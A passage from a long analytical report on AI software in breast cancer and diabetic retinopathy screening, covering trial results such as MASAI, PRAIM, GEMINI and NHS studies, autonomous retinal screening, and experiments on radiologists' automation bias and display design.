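Settling disagreements also takes up some of the time that the software saves. If each disagreement takes one more reading to settle, replacing a radiologist cuts the total from 20,500 readings to 11,000, a saving of 46%. If each needs a panel of three, the saving falls to 40%. In de Vries and colleagues' model, the main arrangement saved 31% of readings with one arbitrator but only 19% with three. But a screening mammogram takes only 30 to 60 seconds to read, and the Norwegian study *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* concluded that halving this work would have a low to moderate effect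 on radiologists' overall workload.

### How many cancers would go unread?

The three cancers in the low-score group matter most when nobody reads that group's mammograms, and the real number could be quite different. In PRAIM, 45 of the 2,881 cancers found, or about one in 60, were in mammograms tagged as normal. The true share is probably higher, because this count leaves out cancers that the radiologists also missed.

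Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) give a much higher figure in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*. They applied Mirai, an open-source model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next year, to 114,229 old mammograms from one American centre. At a threshold that would have left 56% of the mammograms unread, the unread group held 123 of the 864 cancers, or eight to nine in 60. They counted cancers found within a year as well as those found at screening. They weren't trying to show how well Mirai performs, and software built to detect cancers might do better.

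Radiologists would have missed some of those cancers anyway. Bernstein and colleagues therefore separate the gross loss, which is all cancers in the unread group, from the net loss, which is only those that radiologists had caught. Of the 123 cancers, radiologists had caught 75 and missed 48. At that rate, they would have found about two of the three in the 10,000-woman example. They had also recalled 4,109 healthy women in the unread group, so leaving it unread would have spared about 55 women a needless recall for each cancer in the net loss.

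Bernstein and colleagues consider whether radiologists might do better with a shorter list that has a higher proportion of cancers. At this threshold, radiologists had missed 100 cancers among the mammograms they would still read. If they now found 30 of these, the net loss would fall from 75 cancers to 45. With a lower threshold that left 36% of mammograms unread, the same improvement would more than offset the 30 cancers lost. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that the 30% improvement is hypothetical. It also wouldn't help the women whose cancers went unread, because the extra cancers found would be in other women.

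### Diabetic retinopathy without a reader

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can cause blindness if doctors don't find and treat it in time. IDx-DR, a system from the American company IDx, checks photographs of the back of the eye for signs of the disease. It doesn't require a clinician to interpret the photographs, while double reading requires two.

A staff member at a primary care clinic takes four photographs. The software checks within seconds whether they are good enough and, if not, reports whether the problem is the area covered or the quality. It then looks for signs such as tiny bulges in blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines them into one result. If it detects more than mild disease, the patient should see an eye specialist. Otherwise, guidelines recommend another check in a year.

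Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested IDx-DR on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. IDx is among the affiliations listed on the paper. The reported sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, using a statistical model that the researchers had specified in advance. The raw counts, for the 819 people with both a result from the software and a full expert grading, come to nearly the same thing:

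| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild disease | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| No disease or mild disease | 65 | 556 | 621 |

An eye specialist can correct the 65 false alarms, though each requires a visit. Nobody can correct the 25 misses before the next check, because a negative result ends the process until then. Most of the misses were fairly early disease. The software flagged all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, the most severe form, and 47 of the 51 people found to have sight-threatening disease on photographs and a more detailed retinal scan.

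Another 33 people got no result because their photographs weren't good enough, and 10 of them had more than mild disease. A clinic therefore needs another way to examine people whose eyes are hard to photograph. The software also checks for only one disease. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software did not flag six of them. An eye specialist looking at the same photographs might have noticed the enlarged cups.

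Testing and training before use took the place of a person's review of each case. Staff had four hours of training, and the developers locked the software beforehand so that nobody could adjust it during the trial. The researchers had discussed minimum targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity with the FDA, and they compared the software with gradings by an independent reading centre that had better photographs. They tested the software together with the staff who would use it, which was not done at first for computer-aided detection in mammography. However, a negative result still fails by the four tests for built-in oversight, because no person judges the images before it takes effect.

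The strongest argument for accepting this is that many patients would otherwise get no examination. Abràmoff and colleagues write that fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended. They also cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found only 33% to 73% of cases by a comparable standard. By contrast, women in a European screening programme already have two people reading their mammograms, so removing both takes away an existing safeguard.

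Flags were also much more reliable than in breast screening. About 73% of the people flagged had the disease, whereas only about 4% of American women recalled after a mammogram have breast cancer. The trial recruited some patients at higher risk, so the share would be lower in an ordinary clinic, but specialists would still be unlikely to spend most of their time on false alarms. The trial measured accuracy on a single occasion and didn't follow patients to see whether fewer of them lost their sight. In a later Dutch study, sensitivity ranged from 79% to 91% depending on the grading standard, according to the review *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*.

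In 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI system in any field of medicine to receive FDA authorisation. Primary care clinics now use it under the name LumineticsCore. *Artificial intelligence in managing retinal disease* lists EyeArt, from the American company Eyenuk, as another system that the FDA allows to work without human evaluation. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, report three pivotal studies of a third system, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients.

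*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* points out that such systems gain speed and reach by giving up continual feedback from clinicians. Specialists who examine referred patients can still report false alarms if somebody collects their findings. But a patient whose disease the software missed looks the same in the clinic's records as a healthy one, at least until the next examination.

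## What have trials of these arrangements in breast screening found?

Screening staff know within weeks how many cancers they have found, but they learn about missed cancers only when women develop symptoms or return for the next round. The researchers running MASAI, the Swedish trial, followed women for two years to count the missed cancers. When the trial's final report appeared in January 2026, AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* called MASAI the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening with published results. The other large studies have weaker designs. In some, radiologists chose when to use the software, and in others, researchers calculated what an arrangement would have done without trying it on patients.

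### MASAI

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI team randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to double reading without AI. After 19 exclusions, the AI group had 53,043 women and the double-reading group had 52,872, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In the AI group, only mammograms with the top score of 10 had two readers.

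The team published its results in three stages, which the review *Augmentation or erosion* notes are easy to confuse because they cover different populations and outcomes. In the interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p=0.052). *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that a later analysis found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29%, with 44% less reading work. If the 44% refers only to initial readings, radiologists did about 112 readings for every 100 women instead of 200, so roughly one woman in eight had a second reader.

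The final report, by Gommers and colleagues, covers interval cancers, which occurred in 82 women in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000) and 93 in the double-reading group (1.76 per 1,000).

The MASAI trial tested for non-inferiority, meaning that the new arrangement is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was 20%, which set a limit of about 2.1 interval cancers per 1,000 in the AI group. The ratio of the AI group's interval cancer rate to the control group's was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end of that interval is below 1.20, so the new arrangement met the test for non-inferiority.

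The same interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Headlines such as AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* describe the counts correctly, but the trial didn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers (p=0.41). The result also depends on the choice of margin, since the same data would have failed the test with a margin of 10%. Accepting a small possible loss is reasonable if the new arrangement has some other advantage, and here it saved radiologists a lot of time. But a programme with plenty of radiologists might want a stricter margin.

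The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer interval cancers of the subtypes that tend to be more aggressive (43 compared with 59). Gommers and colleagues report these differences without claiming that they are statistically significant.

### Where did the extra cancers come from?

Sensitivity was significantly higher in the AI group (80.5% versus 73.8%), while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it can rise clearly when screening finds more cancers, even if interval cancers don't clearly fall. The published rates imply that screening found about 339 cancers in the AI group and 264 in the other group, a difference of about 75, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers.

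Most of the other 64 or so were presumably cancers that double reading would have found at a later screening round, or that would never have caused symptoms. Finding either kind raises sensitivity. Earlier detection may allow gentler treatment, but detecting a cancer that would never have caused symptoms is overdiagnosis, which leads to treatment that does only harm.

There is some evidence for the more favourable explanation. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes the additional cancers as mostly small, invasive and without spread to the lymph nodes, and sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones. The European panel concludes that the benefit is probably genuine. However, according to the counts in *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, 22 of the 41 extra cancers in the interim analysis were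 in situ. Small invasive cancers can also grow very slowly. The next screening round would help to settle this, because women from the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find if AI mainly brought diagnoses forward.

MASAI also tested one product in one country. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), the researchers list the use of a single mammography vendor as a limitation.

### PRAIM and its alert

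PRAIM was larger and more varied. Eisemann and colleagues analysed data from 461,818 of the 463,094 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The screening involved 119 radiologists and used mammography machines from five manufacturers. Three of the paper's authors worked for Vara, which makes the software.

In PRAIM, a woman was in the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists used the AI-supported viewer. For 59% of that group, only one did, so the study mostly compares double reading without AI to double reading in which one of the two radiologists used AI.

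The study's software shows an alert only when it rates a mammogram highly suspicious and the radiologist has already judged it normal. Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, it rated 3,959 mammograms highly suspicious. It showed the alert for 2,233 of them, and the radiologist had presumably already noticed something in the rest. Radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts and rejected 1,156. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

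The alerts had a high yield by the standards of screening. About one displayed alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, and 38% of the women recalled after an accepted alert had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may slightly overstate the benefit, because in Germany either radiologist can send a woman to the consensus conference, so the other radiologist might have caught some of them.

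Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct, so radiologists may have prevented needless recalls or left cancers undetected by rejecting them. Eisemann and colleagues plan to check for cancers among these women after two to three years.

Of the 204 cancers found through the alert, 61 (30%) were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), an early form of the disease, compared with 17% of all cancers in the control group. In the main analysis, detection of DCIS rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, but this increase was not statistically significant. More than half of the extra cancers were therefore DCIS, for which overdiagnosis is a greater concern than for invasive cancer.

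### When radiologists choose their cases

Radiologists in PRAIM decided for each mammogram whether to use the AI-supported viewer. Some preferred to use it for mammograms tagged "normal" and to read the rest in their usual software, partly because the AI-supported viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together. As a result, 59.4% of mammograms in the AI group had a normal tag, compared with 53.3% in the control group. The control group therefore had a higher proportion of suspicious mammograms, and probably of cancers.

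Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this with propensity scores. They estimated how likely each mammogram was to end up in the AI group, given the pair of radiologists and the software's prediction. They then gave the most weight to mammograms that could easily have ended up in either group. The correction made a large difference:

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw count | 6.4 | 6.0 |
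| Cancers found, after correction | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, raw count | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after correction | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The corrected gain in detection is 17.6%, with a confidence interval from 5.7% to 30.8%. The raw counts also show a gain, so some gain is plausible even if the statistical model behind the correction is unreliable. The claim that AI didn't increase recalls is less certain because it depends on that model. In the raw counts, the AI group had 16% more recalls, and the correction changes this to a slight reduction. This is probably because pairs of radiologists who recall many women also used the software more often, which would be a good reason to correct the figures.

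They also ran a placebo analysis, in which the estimated effect should be about zero if the correction worked. The estimate was 0.8%, which is reassuring, but the confidence interval ran from about −10% to +12%. This kind of correction can't account for factors that influenced a radiologist's choice but are missing from the model, whereas random assignment, as in MASAI, balances such factors on average.

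PRAIM's best-known workload figure, a 56.7% reduction, was calculated afterwards for what Eisemann and colleagues call a "fictitious scenario", in which nobody reads the mammograms tagged normal. In the study itself, radiologists read all of them. They read these faster than the others, but the team couldn't measure reading times in the control group, so the actual saving is unknown. In the scenario, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group and recalls 15% lower. But the 20 cancers that radiologists found among mammograms tagged normal in the AI group would have been missed. The calculation also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining mammograms as they did in the study.

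### Adding the software's opinion after the radiologists have finished

An earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, avoided self-selection and did not need two groups of women. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result, and a woman with a high enough software score went to the consensus discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged her. The researchers could then work out which cancers each combination of readers would have found in the same women. One radiologist plus the software found 261 cancers, and two radiologists found 250. Eisemann and colleagues put the difference at 4% more cancers, with 4% fewer recalls.

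This study was important evidence, when it appeared in 2023, that software could replace one of two readers. Its main weakness is that each radiologist worked in a programme where a colleague was also reading every mammogram. A radiologist who knows that the only other reader is a machine might read more carefully or recall more women. The counts also cover only cancers found at screening, so they don't show what would happen to interval cancers.

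The Scottish GEMINI study used a similar idea in 2023, with 10,889 women in and around Aberdeen. De Vries and colleagues specified 17 workflows in advance but ran only one live, an extra review of women whom the software had flagged but routine reading had cleared. They simulated the other 16 using the readers' recorded opinions and the software's recorded output.

The live review covered 1,345 women. Senior readers recalled 55 of them, and 11 had cancer, in addition to the 106 women whose cancers routine screening had found. Seven of the 11 cancers were invasive. A third reader had cleared four of the 11 women at arbitration before the software's output prompted another review.

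GEMINI's readers reviewed about 122 mammograms for each extra cancer found, while PRAIM's considered 11 alerts. GEMINI's software used a much looser threshold. It was also used only after two readers, and sometimes an arbitrator, had looked at the mammograms, which left fewer cancers to find. Most of GEMINI's reviews were quick, with 63% taking no more than 30 seconds. On its own, GEMINI's live workflow increased recalls by 11.3% and human readings by 6%.

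To save time as well, de Vries and colleagues combined the review with a simulated step, in which the software replaced the second reader whenever its result matched the first reader's decision not to recall a woman. This step alone would have cut readings by 37% and recalls by 12.2% without missing any cancer that routine reading had found. Together with the live review, it would have found 10.4% more cancers than routine reading, with almost the same number of recalls. The live review did find the extra cancers, but the saving of up to 31% of readings was calculated by assuming that readers wouldn't change their behaviour.

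An IT fault that logged staff out after 30 minutes of inactivity kept 4,992 women's images from reaching the software, although these women's recall and cancer rates were much like everyone else's. The software excluded another 1,260 examinations that fell outside its intended use. A programme would still need two readers for women like these, so its overall savings would be smaller. De Vries and colleagues don't yet have the three years of follow-up that would show whether the reviewers wrongly cleared any of the other 1,290 women.

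### Google's software in the NHS

Two papers published together in March 2026 tested Google's software as a second reader for the NHS. Google researchers co-wrote both.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran the software on old mammograms from 115,973 women at five screening services. They followed the women's records for 39 months, long enough to include interval cancers and those found at the next three-yearly screen. By this demanding standard, the software had a sensitivity of 54.1% and a specificity of 94.3%, compared with 43.7% and 95.2% for the first reader. The software flagged a quarter of the women who later had an interval cancer, but marked the cancer's exact location in only 58% of these. If the software had replaced the second reader at services that arbitrate every recall, it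 and the first reader together would have picked up 17.7% more cancers before arbitration.

Kelly and colleagues also ran the software on new mammograms from 9,266 women at 12 London sites, without affecting their care. It flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, about two to three times the first readers' recall rates. The team had set the thresholds using images from 2016, and they no longer suited the 2023 mammograms. After about two weeks, the team raised the thresholds, which lowered the rates to 6.7% and 10%. A programme using the original thresholds in live screening would have sent far more women to arbitration than planned.

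In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) studied how human arbitrators would respond to the software's flags. They compared two pairings for 45,602 women from two London centres: the original first and second readers, and the original first reader with the software. Whenever a centre's rules called for arbitration, two of the study's 22 readers reviewed the case together and decided whether to recall the woman. The readers made 8,732 such decisions.

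The software increased arbitration at both centres. At the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, arbitrated cases rose by 142%, from 891 to 2,158. At the other, which already arbitrates every recall, they rose by 22%, from 2,558 to 3,125. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still fall by 36% and 44% respectively, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading.

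Final sensitivity was 49.2% with the software and 48.0% with two readers, and final specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%, respectively. The software was non-inferior on both measures, with a margin of five percentage points. That margin is fairly wide for specificity, since a five-point drop would mean about 50 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women, and Warren and colleagues acknowledge that they could have used a tighter one.

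Before arbitration, however, the software had looked considerably better at finding cancers early. The table shows the percentage of women in each group whom at least one reader wanted to recall and the percentage still recalled after arbitration.

| | Two readers, before | Two readers, after | Reader and software, before | Reader and software, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at that screen | 100.0 | 92.6 | 99.1 | 92.3 |
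| Later interval cancer | 15.4 | 5.9 | 32.4 | 8.8 |
| Cancer found at next screen | 12.8 | 5.5 | 34.0 | 8.1 |
| No cancer | 8.7 | 3.5 | 11.8 | 3.2 |

Arbitration removed most of the software's apparent advantage. The arbitrators overruled its correct flags for 93 women with cancer. Routine screening had found only 13 of these cancers, while 28 were interval cancers and 52 were found at the next screen.

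The arbitrators often had little evidence to go on. Experts could locate the cancer on the mammograms of 84 of the 93 women. The software had marked only the right place in 24 of them, marked the right place along with wrong areas in 20, and missed the location altogether in 36. The remaining four women had more than one cancer, and the software had marked one correctly but not another. When the software had marked the wrong spot, a recall might not have led doctors to the cancer anyway. The arbitrators could also compare earlier mammograms, which this version of the software didn't use, and an area that hasn't changed in three years usually seems harmless.

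They were also right much more often than they were wrong, overruling the software in 2,307 of the 3,124 cases where it flagged a healthy woman. In their summary for Google, *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Xi and Golden (2026) take the 93 overruled cancers as a reason to build experts' trust and make the software's output easier to explain. If experts trusted the software more, they would probably catch some of these cancers, but they would also let through more false alarms unless the software improved.

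The arbitrators knew that their decisions wouldn't affect any patient, and most were new to the software. They might treat its flags differently after a year of using it on real cases.

### What is the human check worth?

MASAI is the strongest of these studies, but it can't show how much of the gain came from the marks on suspicious areas and how much from giving high-scoring mammograms two readers who knew that the software found them suspicious. Compared with the control group, fewer mammograms in the AI group had a second reader, and the readers also saw marks and risk scores. The trial measured only the combined effect of these changes.

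MASAI also had no group in which the software decided alone, or in which a single radiologist read without it. Either would have helped to measure what the remaining radiologist contributes. The nearest substitute is an older meta-analysis, cited in MASAI's interim report (Lång, Larsson and colleagues, 2023), which estimated that a second human reader finds 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 people screened. In MASAI, detection rose by 1.4 per 1,000 even though only one radiologist read most women's mammograms. The software therefore seems to have more than made up for the missing second reader, but this doesn't show that a programme could remove the other radiologist too.

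Warren and colleagues come closer to measuring the effect of human intervention, because they recorded the results before and after it. Their percentages imply that arbitration in the software group spared about 3,900 of 44,879 healthy women a recall, but also ruled out recall for about 117 of 723 cancers that the first reader or the software had flagged. That is roughly 33 healthy women spared for each cancer not recalled. Most of the 117 were interval or next-round cancers, and nobody can tell how many of them a recall would have found. The ratio also measures only the effect of arbitration, since a human had already done the first reading in every case.

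PRAIM and GEMINI both show how many of the software's suggestions people rejected, but without follow-up neither can yet show how many of the rejected suggestions had correctly flagged a cancer. Sossavi and colleagues separated the second reader's behaviour from the first reader's accuracy in a small reader study, but it was not run under screening conditions.

The average across studies is also less impressive than MASAI's result. In the meta-analysis by Sossavi and colleagues, which pooled just over a million screens, arrangements with AI found practically the same number of cancers as double reading (a ratio of 1.01) and led to the same number of recalls (1.00). But many retrospective studies can't count every cancer the software detects, because if it flagged a woman in old records whom no radiologist had recalled, nobody did the tests that might have confirmed a cancer. The pooled studies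 also used different software in different arrangements, so the average doesn't predict how any one arrangement would perform.

### The EDITH trial

The UK National Screening Committee doesn't recommend AI for the NHS breast screening programme and has previously judged the evidence insufficient in quality and quantity, according to the University of Aberdeen's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*. EDITH is meant to provide some of the missing evidence by evaluating AI in breast screening at sites across the UK. The University of Aberdeen, NHS Grampian and the University of Glasgow will jointly lead the Scottish part.

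In March 2026, Warren and colleagues still described EDITH as an upcoming trial. They hope it will draw on what they learned about arbitration. So far, the British evidence on arbitration comes mainly from simulations and from readers whose decisions did not affect patients.

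## Do professionals notice when the machine is wrong, and can the display help?

In a working clinic, nobody knows at the time which of the software's outputs are wrong, so researchers measure how often people catch its errors using old cases with known outcomes, and some plant the errors themselves. In the best-known experiment of this kind in breast imaging, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with the help of what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first 10 were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

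| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better when the suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced ones chose the right category less than half the time. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high.

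These figures overstate what would happen in a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion* cautions against applying them directly to practice, because the system was simulated and wrong so often. The figures also compare mammograms with right advice to mammograms with wrong advice, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done without advice. A wrong category isn't always a missed cancer or a needless recall, since categories 1 and 2, for example, lead to the same next step.

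### When the software leaves a cancer unmarked

Taib, Partridge and colleagues at the University of Nottingham later ran a similar test with a real product, described in *Automation bias in action* (2026). They recruited 10 readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. Cameras tracked the readers' eyes as they interpreted 60 mammograms without AI and then, at least six weeks later, the same 60 with marks from Lunit's commercial software.

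The software had missed the cancer in 14 of the 60 cases and wrongly marked a healthy woman's mammogram in another 14. On the missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI (10 of the 14 found) and 39% with it (five or six found). On the wrongly marked mammograms, their median specificity rose from 21% without AI (three of the 14 women correctly cleared) to 39% with it (five or six cleared).

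The second result is surprising because you might expect false marks to cause more false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which the software made three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the 10 readers would have recalled the woman when reading unaided, but only two did with the marks showing. The low scores may have reassured them.

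A plausible reason people handle the two errors so differently is that a mark gives the reader a particular place to examine and, if it looks harmless, dismiss. To catch a missing mark, the reader has to search the whole breast as carefully as if the software weren't there, even though a display with no marks gives them a reason to stop early.

The eye-tracking data fit this explanation. When the software had missed a cancer, readers paused their gaze 0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 when reading alone. Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026) reports that each pause was slightly shorter on wrongly marked mammograms (0.54 seconds compared with 0.56), which Taib and colleagues interpret as a quicker, more superficial review. These differences are small, and they seem unlikely to account on their own for a fall of 32 percentage points in sensitivity.

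The order of the readings allows another explanation. Everyone read without AI first, and on the second reading they recalled fewer women with cancer and fewer healthy women. Readers who had become more reluctant to recall anyone could have produced the same pattern. A control group that read the mammograms twice without AI would have helped to separate the two explanations.

The sample is also small and unusual. The software missed only 14 cancers, so each one counts for seven percentage points of a reader's sensitivity on those cancers. The researchers deliberately set the software's miss rate high, at 35% of the cancers in the test, and the readers had little experience of working with AI. Cancer was also far more common than in screening. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss more as a disease becomes rarer, so readers might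 find fewer of these cancers in real screening, with or without AI. Nobody has measured how much their detection rates with and without AI would differ in that setting.

A narrower search isn't always harmful. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes an earlier eye-tracking study by Gommers and colleagues, in which radiologists with AI support were more accurate and spent more time on the areas it had flagged and less on the rest of the breast. This focus helps when the marks are right but is harmful when the cancer is elsewhere.

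### Experience, and noticing without acting

The Nottingham readers were good at dismissing false marks, but less experienced radiologists may not be. Kim, Schramm and colleagues tested nine radiologists on 20 MRI scans of the brain's arteries (*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, 2025). In half the scans, the software had marked at least one harmless feature as an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that can burst.

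The three least experienced readers gave these features the lowest rating, "certainly not present", in 19 of 30 readings without the software and in seven with it. They also recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times with the software, compared with nine without it. The three most experienced readers gave the lowest rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the software.

The same inexperienced readers also gained the most from the software. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100% with it, so taking it away to protect them from false marks would have led them to miss more real aneurysms. Kim and colleagues didn't test what happens when the software misses an aneurysm. Many of their readers said they weren't worried about that because they trusted the manufacturer to have tuned the product for high sensitivity, but that confidence looks risky given the Nottingham results.

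People may also judge software more harshly than they judge each other. In the double-reading test by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers overturned wrong opinions from software more readily than wrong opinions from other readers. Revealing the source of the first opinion, which the researchers did in half the cases, raised the readers' correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%. Labelling an opinion as AI adds no reading time, so this is an easy improvement.

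But the extra scrutiny didn't make up for the software's extra errors. The final decisions were correct 80.8% of the time when the software read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did. The second readers dismissed some correct marks, all made by the software and mostly on small masses or subtle asymmetries.

Even people who sense that advice is wrong may follow it. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases. Each came with an "AI" estimate of cancer risk that either agreed with expert opinion or was badly wrong. On a five-point scale, the trainees' median confidence in the estimate was 4 when it was right and 2 when it was wrong, so they often noticed a problem. Yet in 19.4% of the evaluations where they chose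 the right BI-RADS category despite a wrong estimate, they changed the management plan to follow the estimate.

Some of those changes may have been ordinary mistakes, since the trainees chose the wrong plan in 16% of evaluations even when the estimate was right. But wrong estimates clearly affected the early-stage trainees, who chose the right plan in 77.3% of evaluations when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. Advanced trainees stayed at about 90% in both cases. A hospital that checks only the diagnostic category could therefore overlook some of the harm. The trainees worked from text, so the experiment can't show how they would search an image.

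### What a lower catch rate costs

The Nottingham figures matter only as much as the software misses cancers and readers rely on it. A simple formula combines the two:

share of cancers detected = machine sensitivity × acceptance when right + (1 − machine sensitivity) × catch rate when wrong

"Acceptance when right" is the share of correctly flagged cancers that the reader agrees to recall. "Catch rate when wrong" is the share of cancers missed by the software that the reader finds.

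Suppose the software flags 80 of every 100 cancers and the reader accepts 95% of those flags, or 76 cancers. (Sossavi and colleagues' second readers kept 303 of 316 correct first-reader marks, about 96%.) If the reader also finds 71% of the 20 cancers the software missed, the Nottingham readers' rate without the software, that adds about 14, for a total of 90. If the reader finds 39% of them, the Nottingham readers' rate with the software, that adds about eight, for a total of 84.

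The calculation is only illustrative, because it combines an assumed sensitivity with rates from small test sets. It does show how the cost changes with the quality of the software:

| Machine sensitivity | Detected with a catch rate of 0.71 | Detected with a catch rate of 0.39 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

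Better software makes fewer errors, so automation bias causes less harm overall. But readers may catch a smaller share of the errors that remain, because the cancers that very good software misses are likely to be harder to see, and readers who almost never find the software wrong have less reason to look for them.

A reader can do better with the software despite the bias. In the example with 80 flagged cancers, the reader and software together find 84. A reader working alone finds 14 of the 20 cancers that the software misses, and so would have to find about 70 of the 80 flagged ones to match that total. A reader who would find only 60 of the 80 alone finds clearly more cancers with the software, even though using it makes them worse at finding the ones it misses.

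The total depends on three things: the software's sensitivity, how many of its correct flags readers accept, and how many of its misses they catch. A change to the display can easily improve one and worsen another.

### An opinion before the advice

With PRAIM's alert, radiologists record an opinion before they see the software's output. This should give them something to compare the output with, but the evidence that recording an opinion first protects people from wrong advice is weaker than one might expect.

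Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan and his colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the software's recommendations by one category. When the wrong advice appeared first, the radiologists followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When it appeared after their own reading, they abandoned a correct opinion for it in 61 of 180 (33.9%). The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because a radiologist who saw the advice first might have made the same mistake alone. Still, forming an opinion first often didn't stop the radiologists from switching to the wrong advice.

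Trainees in another experiment changed their minds less often. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) asked 10 trainee radiologists to reassess mammograms while seeing the software's output and their own earlier opinions. The trainees changed the category in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%. They also identified 82.3% of the breasts that experts considered suspicious, up from 72.0%. The study had no group that looked again without AI, so the second look itself may explain part of the improvement.

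A more certain benefit of asking for an initial opinion is that it leaves a record. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, recommends storing the clinician's first decision, the AI result and the final decision. A hospital can then count how often clinicians changed a correct opinion to a wrong one after seeing the AI result, which it can't do if the software's marks are on the screen from the start.

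The main drawback of having radiologists read a scan unaided before they see the software's marks is the extra time. Kim and colleagues' readers took 136 seconds per scan with the software, down from 179, but they looked at its marks first. A radiologist who reads unaided first loses much of that saving. The extra time may be acceptable in double reading, since both radiologists already form an opinion.

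### A pause for thought

"Cognitive forcing" means interrupting a quick decision to make people think it through. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with 199 members of the public. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly in three-quarters of the questions.

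Some participants saw the AI's suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others had to decide first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The researchers first analysed these three forcing methods as one group, then compared them separately and found no significant differences. The table shows how often people in the combined groups picked the right ingredient to remove.

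| | When the AI was wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| AI with an explanation | 8% | 56% |
| AI with forced reflection | 27% | 57% |

With forced reflection, people followed fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions (48%, down from 64%), so the catch rate in the detection formula rose. People without AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong, and forced reflection made no difference to the overall score. The averages imply that acceptance fell. When the AI was right, people were right slightly less often (roughly 67% of the time, compared with 72%), which would have cancelled out the gain.

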